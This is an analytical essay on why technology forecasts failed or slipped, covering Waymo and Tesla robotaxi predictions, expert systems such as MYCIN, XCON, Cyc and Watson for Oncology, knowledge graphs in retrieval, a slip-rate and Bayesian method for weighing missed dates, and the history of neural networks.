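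A car that receives advice from a remote person can still be Level 4, because the SAE standard distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which the car still does the driving. Brooks therefore overstates the case when he says that cars relying on such advice fall short of Level 4. His objection applies better to what carmakers led the public to imagine than to what engineers meant by the term.

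How often the cars need help is also disputed. In 2025 Brooks cited reports of one intervention every mile or two, while the California filings show 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September, or about one every 200 miles. The two figures may measure different things, since a count of stops would leave out questions a person answered while the car kept moving. Even so, the gap is about a hundredfold, and the filings are the only figures here that a regulator collects.

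### Brooks's own dates

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, at the height of the excitement, and has graded them in public every year since. He said at the time that people would find them pessimistic. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them easy to get right. For example, a prediction that no public freeway will have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021 is correct whether the first lane opens in 2022 or never. In 2022 Brooks asked whether he deserved credit for that prediction when nobody was trying to build such a lane, and regraded it as too optimistic.

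A prediction that something will not happen before a given date can fail only if it happens early, and this has clearly happened once. Brooks said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even inside a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not mark his prediction as a plain error, because humans were still in the loop and the cars often stopped some way from the door. He put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like the predicted achievement but work differently. That category would be fairer if he also applied it to the carmakers' forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that none of the executives' forecasts he collected in 2017 that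 fell due by the end of 2025 has come true.

Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, would open before 2021. That was a closer call than he admits, because Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in October 2020. In his 2022 review, Brooks did not count it because staff were in constant contact with the cars and it gave very few rides. Those are reasonable criticisms of the business, but less convincing reasons to say the service did not exist.

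Robotaxis opened to the public in San Francisco in 2024, five years after the date Cruise had predicted and eight years before 2032, the earliest date Brooks had predicted. Brooks did better on how fast such services would spread. In 2018 he predicted that they would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, and in mid-2026, 18 months before that deadline, he declared himself right. He argued that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not possibly multiply that by five in a year. Waymo had passed ten by September, so it would need to slightly more than triple its number of cities to reach 50. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

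### Date, route, product form and payoff

Almost every company predicted too early a date for driverless cars. At least one of the other three parts of the vision has also proved wrong, so the vision was not just late.

Highways were supposed to come first, because they have no pedestrians or crossings, and Volvo was still planning on that basis in 2017. Waymo instead started on city streets, which nobody on the 1981 highway project would have expected. In late 2025 it offered freeway rides only to customers who asked for them, and in 2026 it withdrew from freeways altogether for more than two months. As the modern approach assumed, the cars can drive themselves on ordinary roads with no new equipment installed, but they also depend on a control room and on people in each city to clean, charge and rescue them.

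Twice as many of the company forecasts concerned cars for private buyers as concerned taxis and deliveries, but nobody sells a private car that can drive itself anywhere. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in all conditions without human help would never exist. The public can use driverless taxis within mapped areas, which in September ranged from about 50 square miles in Tampa to 350 in Phoenix. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes the latest additions, which include Torrance, south of Los Angeles, and Nashville's zoo. The areas now total roughly 1,800 square miles, or about a twentieth of one per cent of the country's land. They hold a far larger share of its people, so a taxi company can start there, which a carmaker with customers in every state could not do.

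Plans that relied on driverless city taxis should therefore be judged differently from plans that relied on private driverless cars, even if both named 2020. The taxis arrived late, but after more than a decade of forecasts there is still no private car that can drive itself everywhere. A company that still budgets for one needs a better reason than Waymo's success with city taxis.

It is not yet clear whether driverless cars will pay off financially. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results inside a division called Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026 the division took in $372 million, 8 per cent more than a year earlier, and lost $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion. The division also includes an internet service and other businesses, so these figures are not Waymo's alone. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualised revenue was $355 million in February, or about $17 for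 each of the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo reported that month. Investors valued the company at $126 billion in the same month, roughly 350 times that revenue, a price based on expected growth. Waymo said then that the money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities in 2026, and by the end of October it had added about half that number.

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money, but the California figures suggest that empty miles matter more. If each of the 161,824 stops took a remote worker five minutes and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, the remote workers would have spent about 13,500 hours helping cars that drove for 2.2 million hours that quarter. That is well under 1 per cent of the time human drivers would have needed. The true cost of remote help is higher, because Waymo has to pay people to wait for the next power cut, but it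 would have to be many times higher to matter as much as the empty miles. With 47.9 per cent of its miles empty, a car drives 1.9 miles for every paid mile, up from 1.7 a quarter earlier. That increase raised the cost of each paid mile by about 13 per cent, even if the cost of running the car did not change.

Taxis with drivers also run empty for much of the day, and a new city always starts with more cars than customers. In October, Waymo received its first debt financing, a $5 billion loan, so its lenders evidently think the business can be profitable. But Alphabet does not publish the cost of providing a Waymo ride, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars in an established city such as Phoenix already cover their costs while new cities cause the losses, or whether the company loses money on every trip.

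## Expert systems and the hand-built knowledge base

The first expert systems worked. By the end of the 1970s, a program at Stanford University could choose antibiotics about as well as hospital specialists, and in 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation received another that checked customers' orders. The trouble began when companies and governments assumed that the same method would spread from a few narrow jobs to most skilled work.

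An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, which a knowledge engineer collects by interviewing experts and reading what they have written. The inference engine is a general program that applies those rules to a particular case. In principle, the same engine could diagnose infections or check orders, depending on its knowledge base.

### How the rules work

Suppose a computer maker wants a program that completes orders before the factory assembles them. An experienced clerk supplies three rules, much simpler than real ones:

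1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the order has a disk controller and the cabinet has no free slot, add an expansion cabinet.
3. If the order has an expansion cabinet and only one power supply, add a second power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive for a machine with a full cabinet and one power supply. The engine compares every rule with these facts, picks one whose conditions hold, carries it out and starts again. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. Rule 2 then applies and adds a cabinet, which causes rule 3 to apply and add a second power supply. No other rule applies after that, so the engine stops. The order now includes a power supply, although no single rule connects it to the disk drive.

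Engineers call this forward chaining, because the program works from facts towards conclusions. In backward chaining, the program starts from a possible conclusion, looks for rules that would establish it, and asks the user for any missing facts. In both cases the program can list the rules it used, so a clerk who disagrees with the result can find and correct any faulty step.

The program has no knowledge beyond its rules. If the order form says that the customer plans to reuse a controller from an old machine, a clerk will leave the controller off. The program will add one anyway, along with a cabinet and a power supply for it. Researchers call this weakness brittleness.

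By the mid-1980s the usual way to build a useful system was to collect many such rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, called this the middle road. More ambitious programs reasoned from first principles, but were too slow for anything except research. Middle-road programs got most of their interesting behaviour from knowledge that experts had put into words. This led to the decade's vision that a program would become competent once enough of what experts know was written down. The vision depended on experts being able to say what they know, on the rules staying easy to maintain as they multiplied, and, in its most ambitious form, on a wide enough collection of rules adding up to common sense.

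### MYCIN and what doctors could put into words

MYCIN, a Stanford program, recommended drugs for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the microbe. An early test on blood infections gave encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues hid the source of the advice from the judges in the next test, on meningitis, which they describe in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

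A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. With the treatment each patient had actually received, that made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them all without knowing who had written each one or that one of the prescribers was a program.

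The judges rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against 62.5 per cent for the best Stanford specialist and an average of 55.5 per cent for all five. The resident scored 45 per cent and the student 30. MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors and three of the specialists never missed a treatable microbe.

The result is better evidence that MYCIN was as good as the specialists than that it was superior. It beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80. The researchers' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed from one another, but that could easily be due to the student, and ten cases is a small sample.

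MYCIN's test supported the premise that experts can state what they know, at least in a field with textbooks, laboratory results and a limited choice of drugs. But it also showed how much experts disagree. Outside specialists rejected more than two-fifths of what the Stanford specialists prescribed. In one case, four judges chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four wanted a second drug with it and marked MYCIN wrong. Whoever writes the rules has to decide which experts to copy, and interviewing experts can't settle that choice.

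Nobody used MYCIN to treat the patients in Yu and colleagues' study, and people read the charts and wrote the summaries that went into it. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept such a program, what it would cost, who would be legally responsible and whether patients would benefit. MYCIN never went into routine hospital use, so in that sense it failed as a product even though its technical approach succeeded.

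### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Digital Equipment put its expert system into daily use. The company sold computers in so many combinations that some orders included incompatible parts and others lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked each order by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and several attempts to automate the work had failed. In 1979 John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began writing a rule-based program for the job, which the company called XCON.

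Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes Digital's early years with XCON from inside the company. When XCON arrived in 1980, it had about 750 rules and could handle many orders, but not reliably enough to depend on. Most of the engineers who took it over were not AI specialists, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. By 1984, XCON had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 computer that Digital made in the United States.

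By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The page gives no method for the savings estimate and no indication of whether it allows for upkeep. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because people must keep correcting and extending its contents. Digital eventually trained new maintainers through a 14-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship, which together took about a year.

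XCON became harder to change as it grew. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that it had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

The three-rule program shows why. If the company starts selling disk drives with built-in controllers, rule 1 is wrong, and so are the cabinet and power supply that follow from it. Someone has to trace each consequence. Three rules can form only 3 pairs, but as XCON grew about eightfold, from 750 rules to 6,200, the number of possible pairs grew nearly seventyfold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. In most pairs, the rules never affect each other, but a maintainer has to find the pairs where they do.

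XCON might still have been an excellent investment. If the $25 million figure is roughly right, Digital could have paid for a large maintenance staff and come out ahead. But the more general premise, that a company could add rules indefinitely at about the same cost each, was wrong. A firm that copied XCON for a less valuable task, or for one whose rules changed just as quickly, had much less room for error. Polit was enthusiastic about the technology but ended by warning other companies against inflated expectations.

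### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made the idea national policy. Its Fifth Generation project was to develop a new kind of computer, designed for logical inference over large stores of knowledge instead of ordinary calculation. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, describes the hope that such machines would work out what a user wanted and then do it, sparing people much of the programming. The project was also meant to bring prestige, and Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, recalled that original research was supposed to answer the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' knowledge.

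Japan's government spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) on the Fifth Generation Computer Project and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). They built a "parallel inference machine", which split logical work among many processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models, one of which had 512 processors.

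When the project ended in June 1992, the New York Times reported, in a story that Watkins reprints, that it had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer companies wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to the story, the project's approach had looked wise in 1982, but the industry had since moved in a different direction, so Japan's willingness to keep to a plan for ten years had become a liability. The story also credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

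Specialists who evaluated the project that month judged it less harshly. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, conceded that it was a total failure if judged by its economic impact so far, which was probably close to zero, but argued that this was the wrong test for basic research, whose effects take many years. Bibel added that the public had mistaken a long-range vision for the project's final targets. That mistake was partly understandable because, by Shapiro's account, the project originally aimed to build complete systems, both hardware and software, that would handle the main computing tasks of the following decade.

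Bibel expected that the long-run effect of Japan's Fifth Generation project might well be enormous. More than thirty years later, that view is much harder to defend, because two of the machines are in the National Science Museum in Tokyo and computer makers did not adopt the design. Yet after the results were known, Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the plan as relevant as it had been in 1982 and valued it most for bringing experts together to agree on the future. Such agreement is useful to an industry, as the chip makers' roadmap was, but the chip makers could also check their progress against a number every few years.

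### Cyc and the search for common sense

The Japanese project frightened American companies into forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas, called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Douglas Lenat began building one of the most ambitious knowledge bases ever attempted there in 1984. He agreed that expert systems were brittle and that collecting their rules was slow. To solve both problems, he planned for his team to write down what the programs lacked, the everyday knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out.

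In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to encode what encyclopedia articles said, then what the writers had assumed every reader already knew. They gave the example of two sentences, "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To make sense of these, a program needs to know that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, which depends on facts about fame, rivalry and how news travels. Understanding an article on coke, the fuel, turned out to require a fair amount of economics, because the article never explained why anyone would turn coal into something else.

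Common-sense knowledge is even harder to extract from people than expert knowledge. A doctor can usually explain why a week-long headache matters, but hardly anyone has ever needed to explain that a person must be alive to hear news. People leave such facts out because they seem too obvious to mention.

Lenat and colleagues gave the project roughly ten years. They estimated that entering the 30,000 or so articles in a one-volume desk encyclopedia, mostly a paragraph long, would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph a day. In autumn 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles, because the general knowledge would already have been entered.

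That was a substantive premise, and it included a number. Ten years later, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported a person-century of work, about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written rules and facts. Lenat now called the exact number of entries a red herring, which was reasonable because one general statement can replace a million particular ones. But the paper no longer reported the number of encyclopedia articles encoded or the rate at which new ones still required new common-sense entries, which could have shown whether the plan was working.

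Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc was reaching closure, meaning it would soon know enough to start learning by reading, and that hopes for the next ten years were very high. In the same article, he was confident that no other approach would work. He gave pairs of example sentences, such as one in which police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" and another in which they do so "because they advocated violence". People can easily tell who "they" are in each sentence, but Lenat argued that statistics about words could not settle it. By 2019, neural networks trained on large amounts of text were answering about nine in ten such questions correctly on a standard test, with no hand-written knowledge of police or demonstrators.

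Cyc eventually went to market. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a version that looked for insider dealing. It flagged a possible case by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with a rule that people who sit together know each other. The magazine already considered hand-written rules old-fashioned. Lenat's slides *Why AI is only Half the Answer* (2018) describe the knowledge base as "more or less done", with only a slight extension needed for a new application.

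In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and complains that many people who know of Cyc dismiss it. Liu does so in *Cyc*, estimating that the project produced 30 million rules and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. Liu finds no evidence that it achieved general intelligence. Liu also blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, which has left outsiders unable to confirm that Cyc has common sense and with few chances to disprove it. Cycorp has nonetheless supported itself with commercial work since about 2016, so Cyc is a modest business success even though it failed as a route to general intelligence.

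### Whether the effort was too small

The 1985 plan for Cyc already included an explanation for disappointing results. It called for connecting Cyc to other programs to see whether they improved. If they didn't, Lenat and colleagues wrote, Cyc might not yet be big enough to have passed the "knee of the curve". That could be true, since some things work only above a certain size, but a supporter can give the same explanation however large Cyc gets.

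The later history makes the argument less persuasive. Between Lenat's 1995 figures and Liu's, the work put into Cyc grew about twentyfold and the number of rules about thirtyfold, and nobody outside the company has reported a knee. Lenat and colleagues had argued that a system can take in knowledge faster as it grows, because a new entry can start as an edited copy of an old one. The average rate rose only from 10,000 entries per person-year (a million in 100 person-years) to 15,000 (30 million in 2,000). These rates are rough because counting methods may have changed, but they suggest steady work by a skilled team rather than a system that had begun to teach itself.

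Lenat is easier to defend today than he was in 1995. Modern language models learned from trillions of words, and the breadth of that text probably explains much of their grasp of everyday situations. Lenat was therefore right that a narrow program stays brittle and that general knowledge has to be very broad. His mistake was to think that people could write this knowledge down by hand, and a larger budget would only have produced more rules of the same kind.

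### Watson for Oncology

The idea of a machine medical expert returned after IBM's question-answering system, Watson, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson relied heavily on statistical analysis of text, so it was not an expert system in the old sense. But Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, was much the same kind of product as MYCIN. It was meant to capture the judgement of leading specialists and supply it to hospitals that had fewer of them. Yu and colleagues had proposed MYCIN for a very similar customer, the practising doctor with little experience of particular infections.

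Auditors for the University of Texas reported that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and let it lapse before doctors used it to treat patients. The auditors examined contracts and spending, and gave no opinion on whether the technology worked.

Most published evaluations of Watson for Oncology counted how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Agreement was 93 per cent on breast cancer at Manipal hospital in Bengaluru, India, and about half on colon cancer at Gachon University's hospital in Incheon, South Korea. Neither result shows whether patients did better. A hospital gains little by buying a system that nearly always agrees with its doctors, and if the system often disagrees, someone still has to find out who was right. Forty years earlier, MYCIN's evaluators had at least used independent judges who were not told which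 recommendations came from the machine.

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from Watson for Oncology. The documents also showed that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the system largely on hypothetical patients, a few hundred for each type of cancer. Like the builders of earlier expert systems, IBM had collected the preferences of one group of specialists, but other hospitals had different drugs, insurers and patients, and their specialists had their own views.

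IBM spent around $4 billion on companies that it folded into Watson Health, its medical division. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. IBM did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. Most of what it sold was medical data and imaging software that hospitals and insurers were already paying for. Watson for Oncology, which had attracted the publicity, had the weakest evidence behind it.

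### Expert systems in European law

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act listed "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", including expert systems, among the techniques that count as AI. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept the phrase in its introductory text but excluded software that only carries out rules defined entirely by people. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission gave as an example of a covered system an early medical program that draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms using knowledge encoded from experts, a description that fits MYCIN.

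The law's broad definition is a weak example of an old vision persisting. Legislators wrote it so that a company could not escape the rules by choosing an unfashionable method. They were not counting on expert systems to succeed or budgeting for them, and if hardly anyone builds such systems, the clause imposes little burden. The definition's boundary is unclear, though, since an order-checking program like XCON could plausibly fall on either side of it.

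### What still works

Businesses use rule-based software every day to prepare tax returns, process insurance claims, check payments and warn about drugs that should not be taken together. It works best when the rules are already written down. Programmers who write tax software don't have to interview experts to draw out their half-conscious knowledge, because the legislature publishes the rules and any changes to them. They must still update the software as the law changes.

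Companies also still build **knowledge graphs**, which store facts as links between named things, such as a drug, the illness it treats and the firm that makes it. Google has used one since 2012 to show facts beside its search results. These graphs are much less ambitious than Cyc, because they only store facts to look up and rely on a person, or now a language model, to supply the common sense.

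Developers usually connect stored knowledge to a language model through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers. Some developers replace or supplement the passages with a graph, so that the search can follow links between documents. Often a language model builds the graph by reading the documents, which removes much of the manual work that limited XCON and Cyc.

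Whether the structure improves accuracy depends on the question. In 2023 Juan Sequeda and colleagues at data.world, a company that sells knowledge-graph software, asked GPT-4 business questions about an insurance database. It answered 16 per cent correctly when it worked from the database directly and 54 per cent when the researchers gave it a knowledge graph describing what the data meant. However, the company had an interest in finding a gain, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

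Graphs do less well in independent comparisons with ordinary text search. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han et al., 2025) found that plain passages did better on questions with a single, detailed answer, while graphs helped when the answer required combining facts from several places. One reason, familiar from the 1980s, was that the knowledge base was incomplete. About a third of the answers were missing from the graph that a language model built from the documents. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang et al., 2025) found that graphs were most useful for complex questions and often added nothing to simple ones, while making the text that the model had to read much longer and so more expensive to process.

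Language models have improved much since those tests, and a stronger model may combine facts from plain passages without a graph. It still has to be given current facts, such as this morning's stock levels or a contract signed yesterday. For a firm with such records, the cheapest useful step is usually to keep them accurate and searchable, and to pay for a graph only if tests on the firm's own questions produce better answers with one than without.

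## What a missed date shows

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues estimated that Cyc would take roughly ten years. Ten years later, Lenat had high hopes for the next ten. A delay like that can mean that the work is slow or that it will never succeed, and a planner can't tell which from the missed date alone. Two simple measures show how reliable a series of predicted dates is.

A forecast's **horizon** is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the predicted date. The **slip rate** between two forecasts of the same event is the number of years the predicted date moved, divided by the number of years between the forecasts. Suppose a manager says in 2020 that a product will be ready in 2024, then says in 2022 that it will be ready in 2025. The date moved one year in two, so the slip rate is 0.5. The product is behind schedule, but the forecast horizon has shrunk from four years to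 three.

The slip rate always equals 1 minus the yearly fall in the horizon. At a slip rate of 0, the forecast date has not changed. At 1, the product is as far away as it was before. Jameson Wetmore noticed this pattern in driverless cars, which were always twenty years off. Above 1, the product is getting further away, and below 0, the forecaster has moved the date earlier.

### Tesla's dates

Tesla's record is a useful test because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has been naming dates for more than a decade. In January 2016 Musk said that within two years a customer in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York, though he conceded that this might be "slightly optimistic", but not significantly so (Carrier Management, 2016). By October he was promising a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fortune, 2016). That year ended without one, and in February 2018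 Musk said the trip could probably happen within three months, or six "in the outside", a remark Gizmodo later quoted alongside the original tweet.

The table adds statements Musk made at a TED conference in 2017, at an investor event in 2019 and on earnings calls. Each horizon runs to the end of the period the speaker named.

| Said in | Date named | Horizon in years | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
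| January 2016 | January 2018 | 2.0 | Owners can summon a car across the country | Missed |
| October 2016 | End of 2017 | 1.2 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | Missed |
| April 2017 | End of 2017 | 0.7 | The same trip, with nobody touching the controls | Missed |
| February 2018 | August 2018 | 0.5 | The same trip | Missed |
| April 2019 | End of 2020 | 1.7 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | Missed |
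| January 2021 | End of 2021 | 0.9 | The car drives more reliably than a person | Missed |
| July 2025 | End of 2025 | 0.4 | Driverless rides for about half the US population | Missed |
| October 2025 | End of 2025 | 0.2 | At least 500 robotaxis around Austin | Missed |
| October 2026 | Mid-2027 | 0.7 | Customers' own cars drive unsupervised | Not yet due |

Between the first row and the last, the promised date for the car moved 9 years, from 2018 to 2027, while about 10.75 years passed. The slip rate is therefore 0.84, or 0.88 when counting to the end of June 2027 instead of in whole years, which means the promised date got less than two months closer with each year that passed.

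A slip rate of 0.84 understates Tesla's delay, because the company narrowed its claim as it moved the date. In 2016, the claim was that a car could drive itself to its owner from anywhere connected by land. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the latest date when he told investors to expect unsupervised driving in customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). But he was describing owners who add their cars to Tesla's own taxi fleet, and Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, noted that Tesla had not yet explained how those owners would be paid or insured. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, a customer's car would drive itself only where the fleet already works, which in October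 meant small parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads. A car with those limits could not leave Los Angeles, let alone cross the country. Measured against the 2016 claim, the date is therefore somewhere beyond 2027, and a date of 2030 would make the slip rate 1.1.

A slip rate near 1 makes a forecast almost useless for predicting arrival. If the rate stays constant, the horizon shrinks each year by 1 minus the slip rate, so the time left is the current horizon divided by that difference. Tesla's current horizon is 0.7 years. At a slip rate of 0.5, the cars would arrive in 1.4 years, not much later than promised. At 0.84 they would take 4.4 years, and at 0.95 they would take 14. Nobody can measure a slip rate precisely enough to tell 0.84 from 0.95 when the claims keep changing, so Tesla's dates are compatible with arrival in 2031 or 2040. They are also compatible with arrival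 next summer, because a constant slip rate reflects only the forecaster's habits, not an engineering constraint.

### What Tesla has on the road

Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at 59 cars in three Texas cities on 9 June 2026. Tesla had not disclosed the fleet's size before new regulations made it public in May. Musk had forecast at least 500 cars around Austin by the end of 2025. Five months after that date, Tesla had less than an eighth of that number across all three cities.

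Then the fleet grew quickly. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it had more than 1,300 cars by 2 December. That is about 22 times as many as in June. The figure comes from Robotaxi Tracker, which combines public records with riders' reports. Many of the new cars are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying the public in Austin in September.

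It is hard to say how many of these cars are in service. Texas had registered 1,107 Cybercabs by the end of November, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Riders will always miss some cars, so the number in service is probably between the two. By mid-November Tesla had also passed Waymo in total registrations in the state, with 1,507 cars to Waymo's 1,321. IT之家, the Chinese technology site that reported this in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), warned that a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers.

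Tesla says its robotaxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles, while Waymo's had passed 200 million by August. Tesla has not said whether its figure includes miles with a supervisor on board. In October Musk declared victory after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, but Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as far nationwide.

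The 500-car forecast now looks merely late, probably by less than a year if cars outside Austin count. The forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020 looks worse than late, because Tesla would still need to multiply its fleet by more than 700 to reach that number. In November 2025, a million robotaxis became one of the targets in Musk's pay package. Musk's tone has been a poor guide to progress, both when he was optimistic and when he was cautious. Huang (2026), in *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check*, found him noticeably more cautious about robotaxis that August, shortly before the fleet began its fastest growth.

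### How much to change one's mind

Tesla's approach to self-driving uses cameras and learned software, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses. A planner who relied on this approach can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each missed date should lower confidence in it. The inputs are how likely the planner thought the approach was to work at all, and how often the forecaster would hit a date if it does work.

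Suppose a planner starts with a 0.7 probability that a forecaster's route works. The planner thinks a working route has an even chance of meeting each date, and a route that doesn't work will miss every date. The chance that the route works but misses three dates is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0875. The chance that it doesn't work and misses all three is 0.3. After three misses, the probability that the route works is 0.0875 / (0.0875 + 0.3), or about 0.23.

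If the forecaster is instead a known optimist, who would hit only one date in five even with a working route, the first figure becomes 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.36. The probability that the route works then falls only to 0.54. The same three misses cut confidence by two-thirds in the earlier case and by less than a quarter in this one.

Most planners don't know which kind of forecaster they are dealing with, but missed dates also help them find out. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, the probability that the route works is 0.43 after three misses. If it does work, the chance that the forecaster is the more reliable kind has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. Misses therefore discredit the forecaster before they discredit the route, and the forecaster's next date deserves very little weight, whether or not it is met. Enough misses still count against the route, since ten would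 lower its probability of working to 0.20 even if the forecaster were a known optimist.

Overlapping forecasts make it easy to count too many misses. The first three rows of the Tesla table count as one miss because they all fell due within a few weeks at the turn of 2018 and concerned nearly the same trip. The two forecasts for the end of 2025 also overlap, which leaves five separate dates. An observer who updated on those alone would have entered 2026 with 0.07 confidence in Tesla's route if they had treated each date as an even bet, and 0.43 if they had treated Musk as an optimist. On 22 January 2026 Tesla began counting miles driven by robotaxis with no safety monitor. The cars worked only in small areas, so this did not settle whether the route can produce a car that drives anywhere. But 0.07 would have been far too low for a driverless taxi, and a single verified ride was better evidence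 than all five dates.

The calculation also depends on the starting figure, and people who like a technology tend to start high. It doesn't help a planner who has no idea whether the route works, but it does keep people from treating a famous optimist's eight missed dates as eight failed experiments.

### Neural networks

Neural networks were a far worse and longer disappointment than driverless cars, but the people who wrote them off were wrong. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a program that learned to sort patterns by adjusting numbers, called weights, after each mistake. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

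In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simplest networks could not do some very easy things. A single unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. No amount of training can make it switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. With neither input on, the total is zero and the unit must stay off, so the threshold can't be below zero. The unit must switch on for either input alone, so each weight must pass the threshold by itself. The two weights together then pass it as well, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on.

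Two layers of units solve the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that layers added power, but they judged that extending their analysis to such networks would lead nowhere, and researchers then had no good way to train the middle layer. Money and students moved to symbolic AI, including the expert systems of the next decade. In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the story of a mathematical proof ending neural network research was partly constructed afterwards by the rival camp.

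The missing training method, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986 through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Computers and datasets were still too small for neural networks to beat other methods at most tasks, and the networks fell out of favour a second time. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an annual photo-labelling contest. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2. Nearly all the leading AI systems since then have been neural networks.

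The failed premise was that one layer is enough, which Minsky and Papert had proved false. Whether a network can learn what it needs from examples was still an open question, but funders abandoned both ideas. A planner in 1970 would have been right to stop funding single-layer perceptrons, but not to conclude that learning from examples had no future.

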